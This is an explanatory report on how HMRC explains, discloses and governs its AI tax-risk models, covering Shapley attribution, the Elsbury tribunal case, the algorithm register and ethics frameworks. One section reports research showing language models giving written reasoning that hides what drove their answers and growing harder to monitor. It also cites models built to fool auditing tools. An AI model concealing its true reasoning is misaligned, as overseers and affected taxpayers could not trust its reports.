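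The limit might cost HMRC some revenue. Readable models do well on tidy tables of figures but may miss patterns in free text, or in the links between thousands of companies. HMRC can measure the loss, however. In the invented example of 100,000 returns, of which 2,000 were wrong, a readable model that caught 78% of the wrong ones instead of 80% would miss 40 more. HMRC might reasonably accept that to be able to explain every flag.

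### Dividing up a risk score

If an authority keeps its black box, it can use attribution methods, which estimate after the fact how much each piece of data contributed to the output. A popular one borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of fact i, and n is the number of facts. S is a set of the other facts, v(S) is the score when the model has only the facts in S, and the sum runs over every possible S, including the empty set. The last bracket is the change in the score when fact i is added to S. The fraction weights each change so that φᵢ is the average over every order in which the facts could be added.

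Suppose a model scores a café owner's tax return out of 100, and two things about the return stand out. Its expenses are high, and its declared sales do not match the card payments that HMRC knows about. The model would give these scores:

| | Card payments match | Card payments do not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal expenses** | 10 | 15 |
| **High expenses** | 20 | 65 |

With two facts there are two possible orders. If the expenses come first, they raise the score by 10 (from 10 to 20), and the mismatch then raises it by 45 (from 20 to 65). If the mismatch comes first, it adds 5, and the expenses then add 50. The averages are:

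- high expenses: ½ × 10 + ½ × 50 = 30
- card mismatch: ½ × 5 + ½ × 45 = 25

Together they add up to 55, exactly the rise from 10 to 65. The method's main attraction is that it leaves no part of the score unexplained.

But an officer who reads "expenses 30, mismatch 25" would not learn that the expenses alone add only 10 points and the mismatch alone only 5. The other 40 points appear only when both are present, and the formula splits them equally between the two.

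This affects how the taxpayer can challenge an enquiry. Suppose HMRC opens an enquiry at any score above 30, and the café owner can show that the mismatch arose because a neighbouring shop borrowed her card machine. An officer who subtracts the 25 points attributed to the mismatch gets 40 and continues the enquiry. But the model gives a score of 20 without the mismatch, so the enquiry should not go ahead. The officer's subtraction would be correct for a different model, in which high expenses alone scored 40 and the mismatch alone scored 35, yet that model would produce the same two attributions.

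The counterfactual the EU court suggested, "without the mismatch, your score would have been 20", works better here. A readable points table would work better still. Everyone could start at 10, with 10 added for high expenses, 5 for a mismatch and a further 40 for both together, which reproduces all four scores. Attribution software can report such combinations too, but a model that uses 50 facts has 1,225 possible pairs and even more groups of three.

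An organisation can also make attributions misleading on purpose. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed this for two common attribution tools in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built models that discriminated by race or sex on real-world data but not on the inputs the tools generate to test a model, so the tools often attributed the decisions to harmless facts. An auditor therefore needs access to the model as well as to its explanations.

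Even an accurate attribution is not a legal reason for charging more tax. A trader can deduct high expenses if she incurred them wholly and exclusively for the business, and the 30 points for "high expenses" don't show whether she did. The mismatch may be evidence of undeclared sales, but the ground for charging more tax would be the sales themselves. Both facts could justify asking her questions, because the law doesn't require a ground for charging more tax before an enquiry is opened.

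### Why a decision was made, and why officials think it was

Nathwani distinguishes the actual reason for a decision from what officials believe the reason to be. When the AI is a black box, officials can usually offer only their belief. He wants HMRC to give the true explanation from the start, even if the taxpayer can later have the decision reviewed, partly because giving honest explanations continually tests whether the AI works.

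The distinction has practical consequences for the café owner. The officer may be sincere in writing "we opened an enquiry because your expenses were high", but high expenses alone would have scored 20 and no enquiry would have been opened. The café owner would then spend her time collecting receipts when she should be asking her neighbour about the card machine.

The distinction is less clear when an officer really decides. Suppose the officer reads the return, notices the mismatch and would have opened an enquiry even without a score. The officer's reason is then the true reason for the enquiry, but it does not explain why this return was selected from thousands, which is a separate step with its own explanation.

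Nathwani thinks there may be a case for exempting risk ratings from the duty to explain, because they are sensitive and may not affect the taxpayer directly, provided that HMRC discloses that it uses AI for them. He would first want to know how other departments use the ratings. With the exemption, his demand for true explanations would not cover the part of HMRC's work where black-box models are most likely.

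### Officials are opaque too

It may seem unfair to hold software to this standard when nobody can directly observe an officer's reasoning. People are often wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many explained a choice they had not made.

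Nathwani points out that a model's bias reaches everyone. This is a good reason to demand more of a model than of an officer, but it mainly supports process-based explanation. If a model slightly overstated the risk for taxi drivers, each driver could still receive a plausible reason for their score, and the bias would appear only when someone compared thousands of scores.

A better reply is that reasons serve to justify a decision and to guide later ones. A court asks whether an officer's reasons are good in law and fit the evidence, not whether they fully describe the officer's psychology. An officer who says "I reduced the penalty because you handed over your records at once" also gives the next taxpayer a ground for asking for the same treatment. A list of attributions, showing how much each input contributed to a model's output, gives no such ground because it does not commit the tax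 authority to deciding later cases in any particular way.

A model's decisions can be easier to examine than a person's. HMRC can rerun a model on the same return, changing one fact each time, and see exactly what difference each fact makes, which it can't do with an officer. If authorities can find out more about a model's decisions than about a person's, it is reasonable to expect them to do so.

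### Reasons that a language model writes

Large language models, the kind of AI behind Copilot and other chatbots, will explain any answer in fluent English, which seems to remove the difficulty. Researchers have tested whether those explanations match what produced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning argued for the answer without disclosing that the hint had influenced it.

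Other Anthropic researchers examined a model's internal activity directly in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when asked how it had reached that answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one, rather than the calculation it had used.

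These models are old, but the problem persists in newer ones. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A more capable model may therefore leave a less complete record of how it reached its answer.

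Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind studies what goes on inside these models. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes how the team adopted a more pragmatic aim, working on tasks that are relevant to AI safety and that it can test on today's models.

HMRC should not expect to prove why a language model included one fact in a case summary and left out another. It can still use the reasons a model writes if an officer can check them. For example, if the model writes that the taxpayer offered bank records on 3 March and cites page 4 of the letter, the officer can check that page without knowing how the model produced the statement. If it is correct, the officer can adopt it as a reason and take responsibility for it. However, this check will not reveal facts that the model left out.

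### Checking an explanation against the statute

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tried to automate a different check, on whether the reason in an official letter legally supports the decision. They used CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, whose administrators must send people a notice explaining any refusal or withdrawal of benefits. OpenAI's o1 language model translated the CalFresh regulations into logical rules and the explanation in each notice into the same form. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then compared the explanation with the rules and the facts.

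They took 50 cases from published appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. For each case they made a faulty version by reversing the outcome but keeping the explanation. For example, a notice might say the claimant's income was too high and then award the benefit. The solver correctly classified every genuine and faulty version in four of the five categories, and 90% of each in the student cases.

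It was less good at identifying which regulation a faulty notice had broken. Its F1 scores on this task ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the system misses the right provision or names wrong ones.

The test was easy, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Each case depended on a single provision, and reversing the outcome creates a direct contradiction. Real notices go wrong in subtler ways, such as citing the right rule with last year's figure. The method also cannot deal with rules that require judgement.

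One of their own cases shows a further limit. A man in San Diego lost his benefit because, according to the notice, his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. This explanation passed the solver's check and was legally sound. His wages of $728.11 a month and unemployment benefit of $1,950.30 totalled $2,678.41, above the limit of $2,082. But at his appeal hearing he said he had been told that the unemployment benefit would not count. The explanation did not specify which income the county had counted, so it left out the one point he disputed.

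This kind of check could still catch some bad letters before HMRC posted them, particularly letters about fixed penalties. But it compares the letter only with the law, not with how the system made the decision, so a letter could pass if it gave a lawful reason that had nothing to do with the result.

### What would be enough for each decision

For **Decision A**, the £100 late-filing penalty, a sufficient explanation fits in a few lines. It should give the date of HMRC's notice to file, the deadline, the date HMRC received the return (or a statement that it has not), the rule and the amount. It should also say that a reasonable excuse cancels the penalty, and how to claim one. The taxpayer can check every item against their own records. A description of the software would add nothing unless the taxpayer disputes the dates, in which case HMRC should be able to show where it got them.

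The officer in **Decision B** needs the figures behind each flag, any combination of them that drove the score, what the score would be if the taxpayer satisfactorily explained one of them, and the share of similar flags raised on returns that turned out to be correct. The officer should then write down a reason for opening the enquiry before sending the notice, which would help HMRC avoid a dispute over whether it came up with its reasons afterwards.

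The law may entitle the café owner to much less, but HMRC could safely tell her that card companies report £15,000 more in payments than she declared in sales, and that her expenses have doubled. She could respond to that at once. This would do little to help tax evaders, since HMRC could keep the weights and the threshold secret and will have to ask her about the discrepancy anyway. If no officer took a meaningful part in the decision, she should also get the counterfactual.

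**Decision C**, the reduction of a penalty to reflect the quality of a disclosure, needs reasons in the terms of the statute. Under Schedule 41, a person makes a disclosure by telling HMRC about the failure, helping it to work out the tax and giving it access to records. The quality of the disclosure includes its timing, nature and extent. HMRC's guidance for officers allows up to 30% for telling, 40% for helping and 30% for access.

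Suppose someone owed £5,000, did not act deliberately, and came forward unprompted more than a year late. The penalty must be between 10% and 30% of the tax. If the officer gives full marks for telling and access but 20 out of 40 for helping, the total is 80%. The penalty is then reduced by 80% of the 20-point range, from 30% to 14% of the tax, which is £700. Full marks for helping would have reduced it to £500.

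A sufficient explanation would set out these marks and say why the taxpayer lost half of those for helping, perhaps because they took three months to send their figures. The taxpayer could then dispute the £200. An attribution showing that the length of their letter had raised the penalty would not be enough, even if it described the model accurately. If the officer worked from an AI summary, the reasons should cite passages in the disclosure itself, so that the taxpayer can check whether anyone read the page where they offered their bank records.

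## How much must a public body disclose about its AI?

A café owner who gets honest reasons for an HMRC enquiry still can't tell whether HMRC's model treats cafés fairly. Fairness depends on thousands of other returns, and outsiders can examine it only if HMRC releases information about the whole system. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a public body for information it has recorded. Departments must also publish some details without being asked, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a government template for describing how a public body uses an algorithm. Both allow exceptions to protect tax collection.

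### The Elsbury case

Thomas Elsbury founded a business specialising in research and development (R&D) tax relief, which cuts companies' tax bills or pays them a credit. Companies and advisers had shown him letters from HMRC with American spellings, em dashes and convincing passages that did not fit the facts of the claim. On 14 December 2023 he asked HMRC how its R&D compliance team was using large language models such as ChatGPT. He also asked how HMRC chose the models, how it protected claimants' data, what effect the models had, what policies governed them and what it planned next.

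HMRC replied in January 2024 that it held the information but would not release it. It relied on section 31(1)(d) of the Act, which exempts information if disclosing it would be likely to prejudice the assessment or collection of tax. Elsbury asked for an internal review and, before HMRC finished it in May, complained to the ICO, which also regulates freedom of information. HMRC sent him some links to published material but maintained its refusal. In September, while the ICO was investigating, HMRC changed its answer and refused to confirm or deny that it held any further information. Section 31(3) allows this if confirming or denying would itself be likely to prejudice tax collection.

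The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) upheld the new refusal in November. The ICO reasoned that ambiguity deterred fraud, because a confirmation would encourage fraudsters to look for ways to avoid detection, while a denial would show them that they had nothing to avoid. This reasoning suits a system that detects fraud, but much of Elsbury's request concerned letters, data security and human oversight, and a fraudster learns little from knowing that an officer drafted a letter with ChatGPT.

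Elsbury appealed to the First-tier Tribunal and won. Its decision, *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), explains that a public body relying on this exemption must identify a harm to tax collection, show that the harm is real and that disclosure would cause it, and establish how likely it is. The panel agreed with Elsbury that nobody had shown that disclosure would cause the harm. It also called HMRC's change of position "untenable", because HMRC had already confirmed twice that it held the information.

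The panel also weighed the public interest, in case it was wrong on those points. HMRC had argued that the public already knew enough about how it checked R&D claims. But the ICO had found no public information that undermined HMRC's refusal to confirm or deny, and the panel concluded that people could not properly debate HMRC's use of AI with so little information. The panel also thought the refusal was doing harm, because claimants already suspected officers of using AI, perhaps without permission, and HMRC's silence strengthened that suspicion and could discourage companies from claiming relief that Parliament wanted them to have.

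The evidence for that harm was weak. Elsbury's evidence went unchallenged because HMRC was not a party and the ICO sent nobody to the hearing. An opponent could have pointed out that many people use em dashes. The panel also found it plausible that distrust had contributed to a fall in claims, from 80,000–90,000 a year to 66,000. But Elsbury had also said that HMRC now challenged about 20% of claims, up from 2–5%, which could deter claimants whether people or AI wrote the letters. The ruling is more persuasive on HMRC's failure to produce evidence of its own. First-tier decisions do not bind later tribunals, as the law firm Linklaters points out.

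The tribunal gave HMRC 35 working days to state whether it had held the information in each part of the request, and then to supply it or refuse with reasons. Some commentary overstated this order, including *HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used*, a blog post by the accountancy firm Azets.

After resisting the request for some 20 months, HMRC answered in autumn 2025 that the R&D team did not use generative AI. This does not contradict its earlier statement that it held information, because Elsbury had also asked about policies and plans.

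Scottish Financial News' *HMRC accused of ‘cover-up’ over staff’s unauthorised use of AI* details the allegations that followed. Advisers said that individual caseworkers had used AI on R&D claims in 2023, and one source told the *Financial Times* that HMRC had disciplined "a number of people" in its small business compliance directorate for using it in correspondence. Elsbury called HMRC's answer "smoke and mirrors". HMRC repeated that it did not use AI for R&D claims. It also said that a human opens, manages and decides every enquiry, and that staff who misuse AI face disciplinary action.

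The Freedom of Information Act is poorly suited to settling this dispute because it covers only recorded information. If a caseworker pasted a claim into a public chatbot without telling anyone, HMRC may have no record to release.

### The public register of algorithms

The government made the ATRS compulsory for its departments in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) extends the duty to agencies and other arm's-length bodies that deal with the public, and puts HMRC in the first phase. The duty comes from government policy, not statute, and the policy sets no penalty for ignoring it. According to the guidance page *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, a department can even meet the commitment by showing how it plans to publish.

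A department must publish a record of any tool, from the pilot stage onwards, that interacts directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on decisions that affect people. Scoring cases for an official to decide can count as significant influence. The duty therefore applies to a model that scores returns for enquiry (**Decision B**), even if an officer takes a full part in every decision. With that level of officer involvement, however, HMRC would not have to give the taxpayer any information under Article 22C.

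AI summaries of taxpayers' disclosures (**Decision C**) are probably covered too, because the policy's examples include a tool that summarises people's submissions for the officials who will decide. The policy excludes civil servants' ad hoc use of Copilot to summarise meetings. An officer who asks Copilot to summarise one disclosure falls between these two examples. The standard applies only to tools that use "complex algorithms", so it may not cover the system that issues late-filing penalties (**Decision A**), which works by counting days.

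Each record has two tiers, according to the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*. Tier one is a short account of what the tool does and why the department uses it. Tier two covers the technical specification, the data, how people review the output, how someone can appeal, what could go wrong and which impact assessments the department has done.

Under the exemptions, a department leaves out of the record whatever it could lawfully refuse to release under the Freedom of Information Act. Usually it should replace the missing detail with a vaguer description, such as the type of data instead of the name of each dataset. If it would refuse to confirm or deny that the tool exists, it publishes nothing. A reader who finds no record therefore can't tell whether the department is keeping a tool secret, has neglected to record it, or doesn't have one. The *Elsbury*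 ruling could also matter here, because a department that can't justify such a refusal to a tribunal has no good reason to keep the tool off the register.

HMRC had published no records in August 2024. By November 2026 it had at least seven, judging by the descriptions in the government's register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, and by individual records. They cover:

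- the VAT Return Analysis Tool
- a service that compares entries on a tax return with HMRC's data and prompts the taxpayer to correct them
- a model that predicts how businesses will engage with the recovery of tax debts
- a tool that sorts customer feedback
- a chatbot that answers staff questions about security policy
- the public assistant, Ask HMRC Online
- a tool that finds unauthorised uses of HMRC's logo, described in HMRC's *Logo Detection and Classification Toolkit (LDK)*

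None of the seven is Connect or a model that selects income tax returns for enquiry.

The VAT record shows that a department can disclose a lot and still leave things out. HMRC names the statistical method, the model version and the free software package that runs it. Anyone with some programming experience could try the package on their own VAT returns. HMRC also says it completed a data protection impact assessment in 2021 and reviews it every year.

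But HMRC gives no figures under "model performance". It reports that the package's developers trained and tested the model, that users found it suitable and that HMRC compared it with other models. A trader can't learn how often the tool flags a correct return. HMRC acknowledges the risk of false positives and relies on "extensive user review" by officers to catch them, but doesn't report how many the officers catch.

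Departments were slow to publish. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register held only 33 records in January, almost a year after the ATRS became compulsory. The government's *Working in the open* says the number had passed 70 by May. Nobody outside government knows how many tools there are, so these counts don't show what share departments have recorded. Tax Adviser's *AI in tax administration* says it is unclear whether the register includes every use of AI.

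The government has asked each organisation to map every tool the policy covers, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). If departments published the totals from these maps, without naming the secret tools, Parliament could at least work out how many records were missing.

### Would disclosure help people cheat?

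HMRC's main argument for secrecy is that people who know how it selects returns will change their returns to avoid selection. The invented risk model for the café shows where this argument is strong. Suppose the café owner is hiding card sales and claiming false expenses, which gives her a score of 65. If she knew how the model scored returns and that HMRC opened enquiries only above 30, she could stop claiming the false expenses, lower her score to 15 and keep hiding the sales.

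A trader who knew only that card companies report payments to HMRC would be safest declaring her card sales. Disclosing a data source that taxpayers cannot alter may therefore improve compliance. It can also backfire, because traders could ask some customers to pay cash.

Statistics on a model's mistakes are safer to publish. Honest taxpayers most need to know the share of flagged returns that turned out to be correct, and evaders can do very little with that figure. HMRC would have to be more careful about publishing the share of wrong returns that the model misses in each trade, because this would show evaders where the model is weakest.

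Departments already disclose more than the ICO's reasoning in *Elsbury* suggests is safe. The government's register includes the Department for Work and Pensions' model for assessing the risk of fraud in Universal Credit advances, which confirms that the department uses that model. HMRC has published the method behind its VAT tool. Neither disclosure should have been made if any confirmation helps fraudsters.

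Secrecy also makes it harder for HMRC to find flaws in its criteria. If nobody outside HMRC knows the criteria, only HMRC can discover that one is mistaken or unfair, and few complaints will prompt it to look.

### Where two courts drew the line

The Dutch government argued in court that disclosing how its fraud detection system worked would help people game it, and lost. The system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), combined personal data from several public bodies, including the tax authority, to find people who were more likely to be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. When SyRI flagged someone, that person became the subject of a risk report, which could lead to an investigation. The authorities did not have to tell the person about the report.

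Civil society groups sued, and the District Court of The Hague ruled in February 2020. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, saying that citizens could adjust their behaviour if they knew them. It also did not give the court enough verifiable information to establish how the system worked. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But it held that the law was too opaque to strike a fair balance between that aim and the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Nobody could check whether the indicators were sound or whether the system discriminated against residents of the areas where the authorities used it. The government did not appeal.

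In 2021, Slovakia's Constitutional Court ruled on eKasa, a scheme in which shops' tills send every receipt to the tax authority online. The authority could use the data to assess automatically how risky each business was, and members of parliament challenged the law. The court held that the law lacked the necessary safeguards, though it did not forbid this kind of risk assessment. It said that people must be able to find out that such a system exists and how the authority uses it, that an individual must be able to contest its mistakes, and that somebody independent must supervise the system as a whole.

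Neither judgment binds a UK court, and the Dutch one came from a court of first instance. But Article 8 also applies in the UK, through the Human Rights Act 1998. A UK claimant could use the SyRI judgment to argue that HMRC may withhold some details of a model but must disclose enough for outsiders to test it. HMRC would probably reply that Connect differs from SyRI because an officer decides whether to investigate and the taxpayer receives notice of any enquiry. That reply would be stronger if HMRC had published something about how its models select people.

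### Showing the model to someone who can keep a secret

An independent body could test a secret model without publishing it. The National Audit Office, which audits HMRC and reports to Parliament, already has a legal right to see government documents. HMRC opens some enquiries at random to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. An auditor could run the model on those returns, compare its scores with what the enquiries found, and publish the error rates while keeping the weights and thresholds confidential. This would provide some of the independent supervision that the Slovak court required.

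*Elsbury* shows that the result of a confidential check depends a lot on who does it. The ICO accepted the reasons for secrecy that HMRC gave it in confidence. The First-tier Tribunal also had access to closed material, but found the risk of fraud "unsubstantiated and unevidenced". Elsbury himself got only a one-sentence gist of HMRC's confidential arguments, so he could not answer them in detail, and the tribunal put part of its own reasoning in a confidential annex. An auditor who hears only from HMRC could be too easily persuaded, which is a good reason to publish the test results as well as the auditor's opinion.

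Suppliers add to the secrecy, and HMRC now depends heavily on some of them, as its contract with Quantexa shows. The ATRS policy warns departments against applying the commercial exemption too broadly. Suppliers whose tools affect the public should accept the expected level of openness, and departments should tell them so when inviting bids, because a department has much less leverage after signing the contract.

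The Court of Appeal dealt with a related problem in 2020, in Edward Bridges's challenge to South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. For commercial reasons, the manufacturer would not reveal details of the data used to train the system. The court found this understandable but held that the police still had their own duty to find out whether the software was biased. By the same reasoning, HMRC should not buy a model it is not allowed to test. The EU court's solution for credit scores, which was to show the trade secret to a regulator or judge, would also suit tax models.

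### HMRC's demand to see taxpayers' software

HMRC wants to see more of how taxpayers' software works. Section 114 of the Finance Act 2008 lets its officers inspect computers when they use their powers to obtain tax records. The draft Finance Bill 2026–27 would extend this power from "any computer" and its associated equipment to "anything" through which the relevant information can be found. The explanatory notes, under *Clause 1*, say this should cover "software applications and logic", code, transaction logs and cloud systems. HMRC could also require reasonable assistance from whoever created or developed the software.

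Suppose an accounting program classifies a trader's van as a business expense. An officer who is entitled to the trader's records could examine how the program reached that result and ask the developer for help. HMRC justifies this on the grounds that modern software may calculate a figure without producing any document that shows how.

HMRC says the clause would support existing powers and would not create a free-standing power to obtain information. It says the present safeguards would continue, including confidentiality, tribunal approval and any rights of appeal. A spokesman quoted in Eastern Eye's *Your AI chatbot history could become part of a tax investigation* said the change "is not about going through everyone's use of large language models".

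Advisers are less sure of the limits. In the same article, Nimesh Shah of the accountancy firm Blick Rothenberg asks whether HMRC could demand prompt histories, chatbot conversations and the audit trails of AI agents. IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax* points out that the draft does not mention AI. These worries therefore come from advisers' reading of its broad wording. Nicola Cain of the consultancy Handley Gill told City A.M. that HMRC's access would still have to be necessary and proportionate under the UK GDPR.

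The critics have a point about chatbots in particular. A ledger contains mostly business figures, but someone asking a chatbot about deductible expenses may also mention an illness or a divorce. HMRC needs a rule for separating the relevant parts of a conversation from the rest. A taxpayer who ignores an information notice because they think it goes too far faces an initial £300 penalty. The clause is not yet law. Consultation on the draft closed in September 2026, and the government has tied the start date to the bill's Royal Assent.

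HMRC has better grounds for inspecting taxpayers' software than the public has for reading all of HMRC's code, because taxpayers must justify the figures they submit and the officers who inspect the software must keep what they learn confidential. But an independent auditor could inspect HMRC's models under the same duty of confidentiality. If a software company must show its logic to HMRC in confidence, HMRC should arguably have to show its own to the auditor.

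## Which ethics and security standards apply, and who enforces them?

An auditor who examined HMRC's models would need standards to judge them by. In its assurance, HMRC mentions "data protection, security and ethical standards" but does not name any. The data protection standards come from legislation. The ethical standards are mostly guidance that the government wrote for its own staff, and the security standards are a mix of criminal law, government policy and voluntary codes.

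### What the government asks of departments

The broadest guidance is the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, which HMRC helped to write. The government published it on 10 February 2025 to replace the Generative AI Framework of January 2024, and extended that framework's ten principles to other kinds of AI. The principles include knowing AI's limitations, using it lawfully and securely, and keeping "meaningful human control at the right stages".

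Under these principles, a department must give people a clear way to challenge decisions made by AI. It must have a human validate outputs where the impact or risk is high, and if the risk is too high it "must reconsider if AI should be used at all". The strictest rule covers services that affect a person's legal status or rights, which "must only use AI to support decisions that must be made by a human". This is stricter than current law. The government based the rule on the old Article 22, but the articles that replaced it allow many solely automated decisions if the safeguards are in place.

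On 18 December 2025 the UK government issued its *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, which replaced an earlier Data Ethics Framework. It had consulted more than 100 users across government, according to Data in government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025). The new framework has seven principles: transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability. Teams should avoid fully automating decisions that could significantly affect people, "making sure a person makes the final decision in these cases".

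The framework is more cautious about explanations than HMRC's promise. The government accepts that it can be impossible to explain fully why a large language model produced a particular output, so it wants teams to work out how much explanation a task needs before they choose a type of model. The framework complements the Playbook and does not replace departments' own guidance.

The UK Government's *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making*, last updated on 29 November 2023, is the oldest of the three documents and in some ways the most demanding. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that decide alone. Any process in which an algorithm makes a significant decision is "required to get ministerial sign-off". The framework also includes a "presumption of publication" for algorithms that enable automated decisions. A department that wants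 an exception must agree it with government lawyers and then get a minister's authorisation. The government recommends formally reviewing each system at least every quarter.

Ministerial sign-off does not fit neatly with HMRC's structure. The framework assumes that officials decide on behalf of a Secretary of State, but HMRC is a non-ministerial department whose powers belong to its Commissioners and officers, partly to keep politicians out of individual tax affairs. A Treasury minister could still approve a model without seeing anyone's tax return. It is unclear whether any minister has approved HMRC's risk models or authorised HMRC to keep them off the public register.

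It is also unclear how much authority the 2023 framework still has. Neither of the newer documents expressly replaces it, but the government omitted it from its list of guidance that the Data and AI Ethics Framework complements. The 2023 framework also still cites the old Article 22.

The government has been slow to bring the rest up to date. Its online AI hub, *How-tos and resources*, is meant to update the Playbook. In July 2026, 17 months after the Playbook came out, the hub's pages on governance, legal concerns and security were still labelled "draft from playbook".

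### How HMRC supervises its own AI

HMRC has had some form of AI ethics framework for years. In the parliamentary answer from before September 2022, published by Parallel Parliament, the Treasury said HMRC was standardising its framework so that the whole organisation would apply it consistently. Nathwani learned in 2024 that HMRC used an internal framework when developing AI, and that its Professional Standards Committee kept the subject under review.

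This committee is the most visible part of the system to outsiders, because HMRC publishes summaries of its meetings. It is a sub-committee of HMRC's Executive Committee. Its members are HMRC executives, two non-executive directors and a few independent advisers from banking, academia and the tax profession, according to HMRC's *PSC Year in Review 2024 to 2025*. The advisers can question HMRC's plans, but the people responsible for those plans also sit on the committee.

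In January 2025 Nathwani and Judith Freedman, who chairs the Tax Law Review Committee, presented his proposals for AI safeguards to the Professional Standards Committee. In its summary, HMRC acknowledges that no binding, tax-specific rules govern its use of AI. But members thought HMRC was "a long way from using AI in the manner hypothesised" and were reassured that it already had technical standards and tested its models before, during and after deployment. They advised HMRC to make sure staff had a defined route for reporting errors and getting them corrected.

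In October 2025 HMRC told the committee that new projects go through an AI "doorway" under its AI Assurance and Ethics framework. This lets HMRC identify them early and decide how much checking and support each one needs. By then it had also set up an ethics working group and a register of in-house AI tools, and was planning to assess the ethics of systems after they went live. Its next steps included identifying and recording every use of AI, so the register was presumably incomplete. Caroline Turnbull-Hall, an independent adviser, described the approach as rigorous and consistent with other parts of government.

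HMRC's ambitions have grown quickly since then. Horton (2026) reports in *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences* that James Mitton, HMRC's chief AI officer, wants HMRC to become "the most AI-enabled tax authority on the planet" and was preparing to switch on AI agents. In January 2025, the committee had been reassured that such uses were far off.

Mitton also runs the group that leads HMRC's transformation, according to his official UK Government biography, *James Mitton*. That should help him get safeguards built into new systems, but it also makes him responsible for both the speed and the safety of adoption. HMRC's published accounts do not identify anyone who could stop a project he wanted to go ahead.

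In the article by Wall, HMRC describes its framework as "tested with external ethics experts". The article does not name the experts or report what they found. They may have examined working models or only read a policy document. Outsiders also can't check whether HMRC has ever rejected a project at the doorway, or how many projects got only "light-touch" assurance. HMRC could publish the framework and these numbers without helping tax evaders.

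HMRC has been more explicit about what it expects of AI built by other organisations. In January 2026 it published *Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you’re a software developer*, for companies whose products help people with their tax. HMRC expects these products to be transparent, secure and ethical, to use reliable sources and to "support, not replace, human judgment". Users should be able to see what data the software used and understand its limitations. The software should flag difficult points of tax law and, where needed, prompt users to check the results. HMRC does not approve products, and taxpayers remain responsible for their returns.

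These expectations closely resemble HMRC's assurance about its own AI. But HMRC gave no performance figures in the public record of its VAT tool, even though it asks developers to communicate their models' capabilities and limitations.

### Taxpayer confidentiality and cyber security

The strongest rule on secrecy is section 18 of the Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005, which forbids HMRC officials to disclose information that HMRC holds for its functions, unless an exception applies. Under section 19, an official who unlawfully discloses information that identifies a taxpayer commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Both sections also cover people who act on HMRC's behalf, which would include many contractors.

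The UK Supreme Court read the exceptions to taxpayer confidentiality narrowly in *Ingenious Media* (2016). A senior HMRC official had talked off the record to two journalists about a man who promoted film investment schemes. HMRC argued that good relations with the press helped it collect tax. The court held that this did not justify disclosing a taxpayer's affairs.

One exception allows disclosure for the purposes of an HMRC function, if it does not break a restriction imposed by the Commissioners. This can give HMRC's internal rules on AI the force of law. If a caseworker pasted a company's claim into a public chatbot to draft a reply, they could argue that answering claims is an HMRC function, but the exception would not apply if the Commissioners had banned the use of public chatbots for this. The courts do not appear to have decided whether entering text into a chatbot is a disclosure.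 It probably is, because the company that runs the chatbot receives the text and may keep it.

Two government schemes cover cyber security more generally. **Secure by Design** requires departments to plan for security from the start of a project, and under the Playbook a service must comply with it before a department deploys the service. **GovAssure**, which began in 2023, examines the systems that departments depend on most. Each department assesses itself against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, and an independent reviewer checks the assessment. The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that these reviews found significant gaps in 58 critical systems across government. The government does not publish each department's results because they would help attackers, so taxpayers can't find out how HMRC did.

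The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a code of practice for the cyber security of AI on 31 January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from its design to the disposal of its data and models. For example, an organisation should keep track of its models and data, secure its supply chain and monitor how its systems behave. The code is voluntary, but HMRC could make a supplier follow it by writing it into the contract.

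### Risks that AI adds

The simplest risk is that someone leaks the department's data by typing it into a public chatbot. The Playbook forbids staff to enter official information into public AI tools unless the government has published it or cleared it for publication. A ban works better if staff have an alternative. HMRC has an AI platform, GAILZ, that runs entirely within its private cloud, according to Equal Experts, a supplier that worked on it.

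Information can also reach the wrong people inside HMRC. An assistant such as Copilot searches the files that a member of staff has permission to open. If somebody shared a folder of sensitive cases too widely years ago, the assistant can find it in seconds, even if nobody has come across it since. Departments should therefore review who has access to which files before they switch on such a tool, and keep checking afterwards.

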